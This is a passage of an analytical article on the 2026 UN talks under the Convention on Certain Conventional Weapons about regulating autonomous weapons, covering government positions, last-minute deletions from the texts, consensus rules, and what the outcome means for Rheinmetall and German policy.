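The CCW's expert group met for 30 days over three years. Its instructions were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a voluntary code, so governments that disagreed about whether to have a treaty could still work on the same text.

The hardest problem was how to write about legal duties in a text without legal force. On Thursday 3 September, the day before the deadline, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, deleted a paragraph for this reason. He said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He added that the paragraph might return in future negotiations, according to the machine-generated transcript published by the United Nations.

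Delegates from Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Austria's said the paragraph had covered "manufacturing and other issues". Armenia separately regretted the absence of a passage on responsible transfers of such weapons and the danger of their ending up in the wrong hands. Human Rights Watch found that the final report also no longer referred to design and development.

These deletions matter more to Rheinmetall than most of the other changes, because a rule on manufacture or transfer applies to the companies that make and export weapons. Without such a rule, a company could lawfully build a weapon that no army is allowed to use. The rule in dpa's German text also covers use but not manufacture or transfer.

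More deletions followed on the last day. The United States and Russia forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's investigation. That requirement was probably the part of the draft closest to what Papperger had asked for in June. The session was closed to campaigners, and the UN's cameras were off. 谭 reports that the American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and that smaller countries could not keep up with the changes.

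The Post relied on documents and three people who knew about the talks. Austria's public complaint the following week supports their account. Austria said that "a few delegations" had introduced many changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, but it did not name the delegations.

The American delegation explained in open session on the Thursday that it wanted the text to state existing law accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not law, since countries belong to different treaties. That is a fair concern, because a careless summary of the law can later count as evidence of what the law is. But it doesn't explain why human review of targets had to be removed entirely, when the group could have kept it as a recommended practice.

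### What governments want

A week after the adoption, governments met again to prepare for the CCW's review conference in November. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another machine-made transcript, shows how differently they understood the same report.

The United States delegate suggested several more years of meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what each country does. He said the experts still had to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and when an army must review a weapon again after modifying it. In November the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to the legal news site Jurist.

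Russia considers existing law sufficient and has seen no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition. It has also called discussion outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) counterproductive. Keeping the talks in the CCW suits Russia because it can block decisions there.

China said it supported developing rules within the CCW, but its earlier statements show that this may commit it to little. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It described such weapons as impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would leave China free to build almost everything else.

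India worried that rules might hold back legitimate research and stressed that countries face different security conditions. Türkiye joined the consensus but insisted that the expert group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument, according to the UN transcript.

Austria, by contrast, argued that another round of discussion would solve nothing. It wants one clear international rule because it fears that differing national interpretations would undermine humanitarian law. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand also asked for negotiations. Panama said that if the conference merely renewed the group's old instructions, the group should meet for no more than five days.

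The Red Cross wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are aimed at people or whose effects nobody can predict. It said the September report mostly restated general principles, and that the people who develop and use these weapons need specific guidance. To stop governments from reopening the discussion, its delegate said repeatedly that the group's work was over, calling it "finished, concluded, finalised and done". In August the Red Cross's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had again called for a binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In 2023 she and António Guterres had asked states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

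The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) also wants binding rules. It objects to the danger to civilians and to what it calls digital dehumanisation, in which a machine treats a person as data to be processed. Better accuracy would not answer the second objection, because a machine that never attacked the wrong person would still be choosing whom to kill.

Singapore made the best argument for patience. Its delegate said a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons did not join. Papperger's call for worldwide rules is based on the same concern.

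### Papperger and Berlin

Germany, France and Britain stand between these camps. All three welcomed the September report. France said the next step could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work on any mandate everyone could accept. Britain, which has long considered existing law adequate, wanted to preserve the consensus and keep military and technical experts involved. The German delegate would have liked a fuller text but called the report an excellent result, given how many ways the talks could have failed. He asked for a "meaningful instrument" but did not say whether it should be binding.

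In their 2021 coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control and promised to work to outlaw them internationally. In Geneva, Germany and France have supported a ban on such weapons and rules for other autonomous weapons.

Papperger's rule, on its most natural reading, is stricter than this, since it would forbid the munition sent to attack any tank in a valley. Germany's approach would probably regulate that weapon rather than ban it, because the commander's order keeps it from being entirely outside human control. So the head of Germany's largest arms company seems to have called for a stricter rule than his government has, unless by "final decision" he meant only the commander's order.

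On legal form the two are closer, since neither Papperger in the published interview nor the German delegate asked for a binding rule.

### Five days in November

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute about procedure. Russia stalled it over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). In a video message, Guterres urged the delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

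A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol, an additional treaty attached to the CCW, by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed. He favours a treaty, but his account of the drafts is the most detailed available.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
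| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand |
| Friday night | first a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
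| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had not instructed him to agree to any negotiations. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, while AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasises Russia's opposition.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument. States will decide only after that whether it is binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat presiding over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry both called the compromise a "significant step forward", Jurist reports. Thöni told AFP that the experts should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under conditions, according to The New Indian Express. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate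 to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down.

The CCW's history includes a precedent for each view. In 2002 its parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded shells and bombs left after wars, without calling it a treaty, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. In 2007 they began talks on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, but those talks collapsed in 2011.

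The cluster munition talks are probably a better guide than the rules on unexploded weapons, under which armies were mainly expected to help clean up and could keep their arsenals. A rule on autonomous weapons would limit what armies may use in battle, and Russia resisted even the word "negotiate". Still, the 2026 decision gives the experts a starting text and a deadline. If governments settle the technical questions by 2028, a later treaty could use their answers, whoever adopts it.

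### How one country can stop the rest

Consensus in the CCW means that nobody formally objects, so a single party can block negotiations. By September, 70 of the 128 parties, or about 55%, had called for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch.

A country that expects to have a veto also has little reason to compromise, while those who want an agreement have to keep making offers. As a result, nearly every change in the last two days brought the text closer to what Russia and the United States wanted, as the table shows.

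A state that could refuse to join a protocol may still have reason to block it, because a treaty can put pressure on states outside it. It can make allies unwilling to host a weapon, banks unwilling to finance it and courts more likely to regard it as unlawful.

The rule also encourages states with very different armies to take part in the CCW, because they know the others cannot outvote them. A text they have all accepted counts for more than one that half of them reject. For a similar reason, South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against moving the talks elsewhere.

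Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. A single state could then not block the start of talks, but it could probably still block the outcome, because Article 8 requires states to adopt a protocol in the same way as they adopted the CCW itself, which was by consensus.

### Trump and Xi

Two leaders can reach an agreement without asking the other 126 parties. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

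The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

If Bessent is right, the two countries with the most advanced AI accept something like Papperger's principle. But "involved" is a weak word, because an officer who approves a mission in the morning is involved in every attack that drones carry out that afternoon. Without a written text, neither country can show that the other has broken the agreement. The Pentagon's new directive will be better evidence of what Trump agreed to, because American forces have to follow it. Russia, whose drones worry European armies most, was not part of the reported agreement.

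### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could also take a text outside the CCW to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt it. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the international arms trade at a conference that required consensus. A few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

A group of willing governments could instead hold its own conference, as others did for the landmine treaty. Norway started such a process on cluster munitions in 2007, and 107 countries adopted a treaty the following year, while talks under the CCW continued.

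There may be enough support for either route. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from the middle of the November conference, though Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. That is well below the 163 that voted for the October resolution, so some governments evidently support rules in principle but are less willing to be bound by them.

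The treaty banning cluster munitions has not stopped their use. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023. But the last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, partly because of political opposition. A treaty can therefore influence a company whose government has not signed it.

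The same treaty has an exception relevant to Papperger's rule. It allows shells with fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb can detect and attack a single target and meets other conditions, such as destroying itself if it fails. The exception covers the SMArt 155, a shell developed by a joint venture of Rheinmetall and another German firm, Diehl. The shell releases two charges that descend by parachute, search for vehicles with their sensors and fire at what they find, without anyone approving the individual target. In 2008 negotiators considered bombs with such sensors safer for civilians than bombs scattered blindly. A new treaty that required human approval of each target would probably ban the SMArt 155.

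Under a treaty without Russia, the German army would have to wait for human approval while its most likely enemy did not, which is the problem Papperger described. Five of Russia's neighbours have just left the landmine treaty over a similar imbalance. Germany might accept a narrower treaty that banned autonomous attacks on people but allowed automatic defence against missiles and drones, since that would put its army at much less of a disadvantage in a war with Russia.
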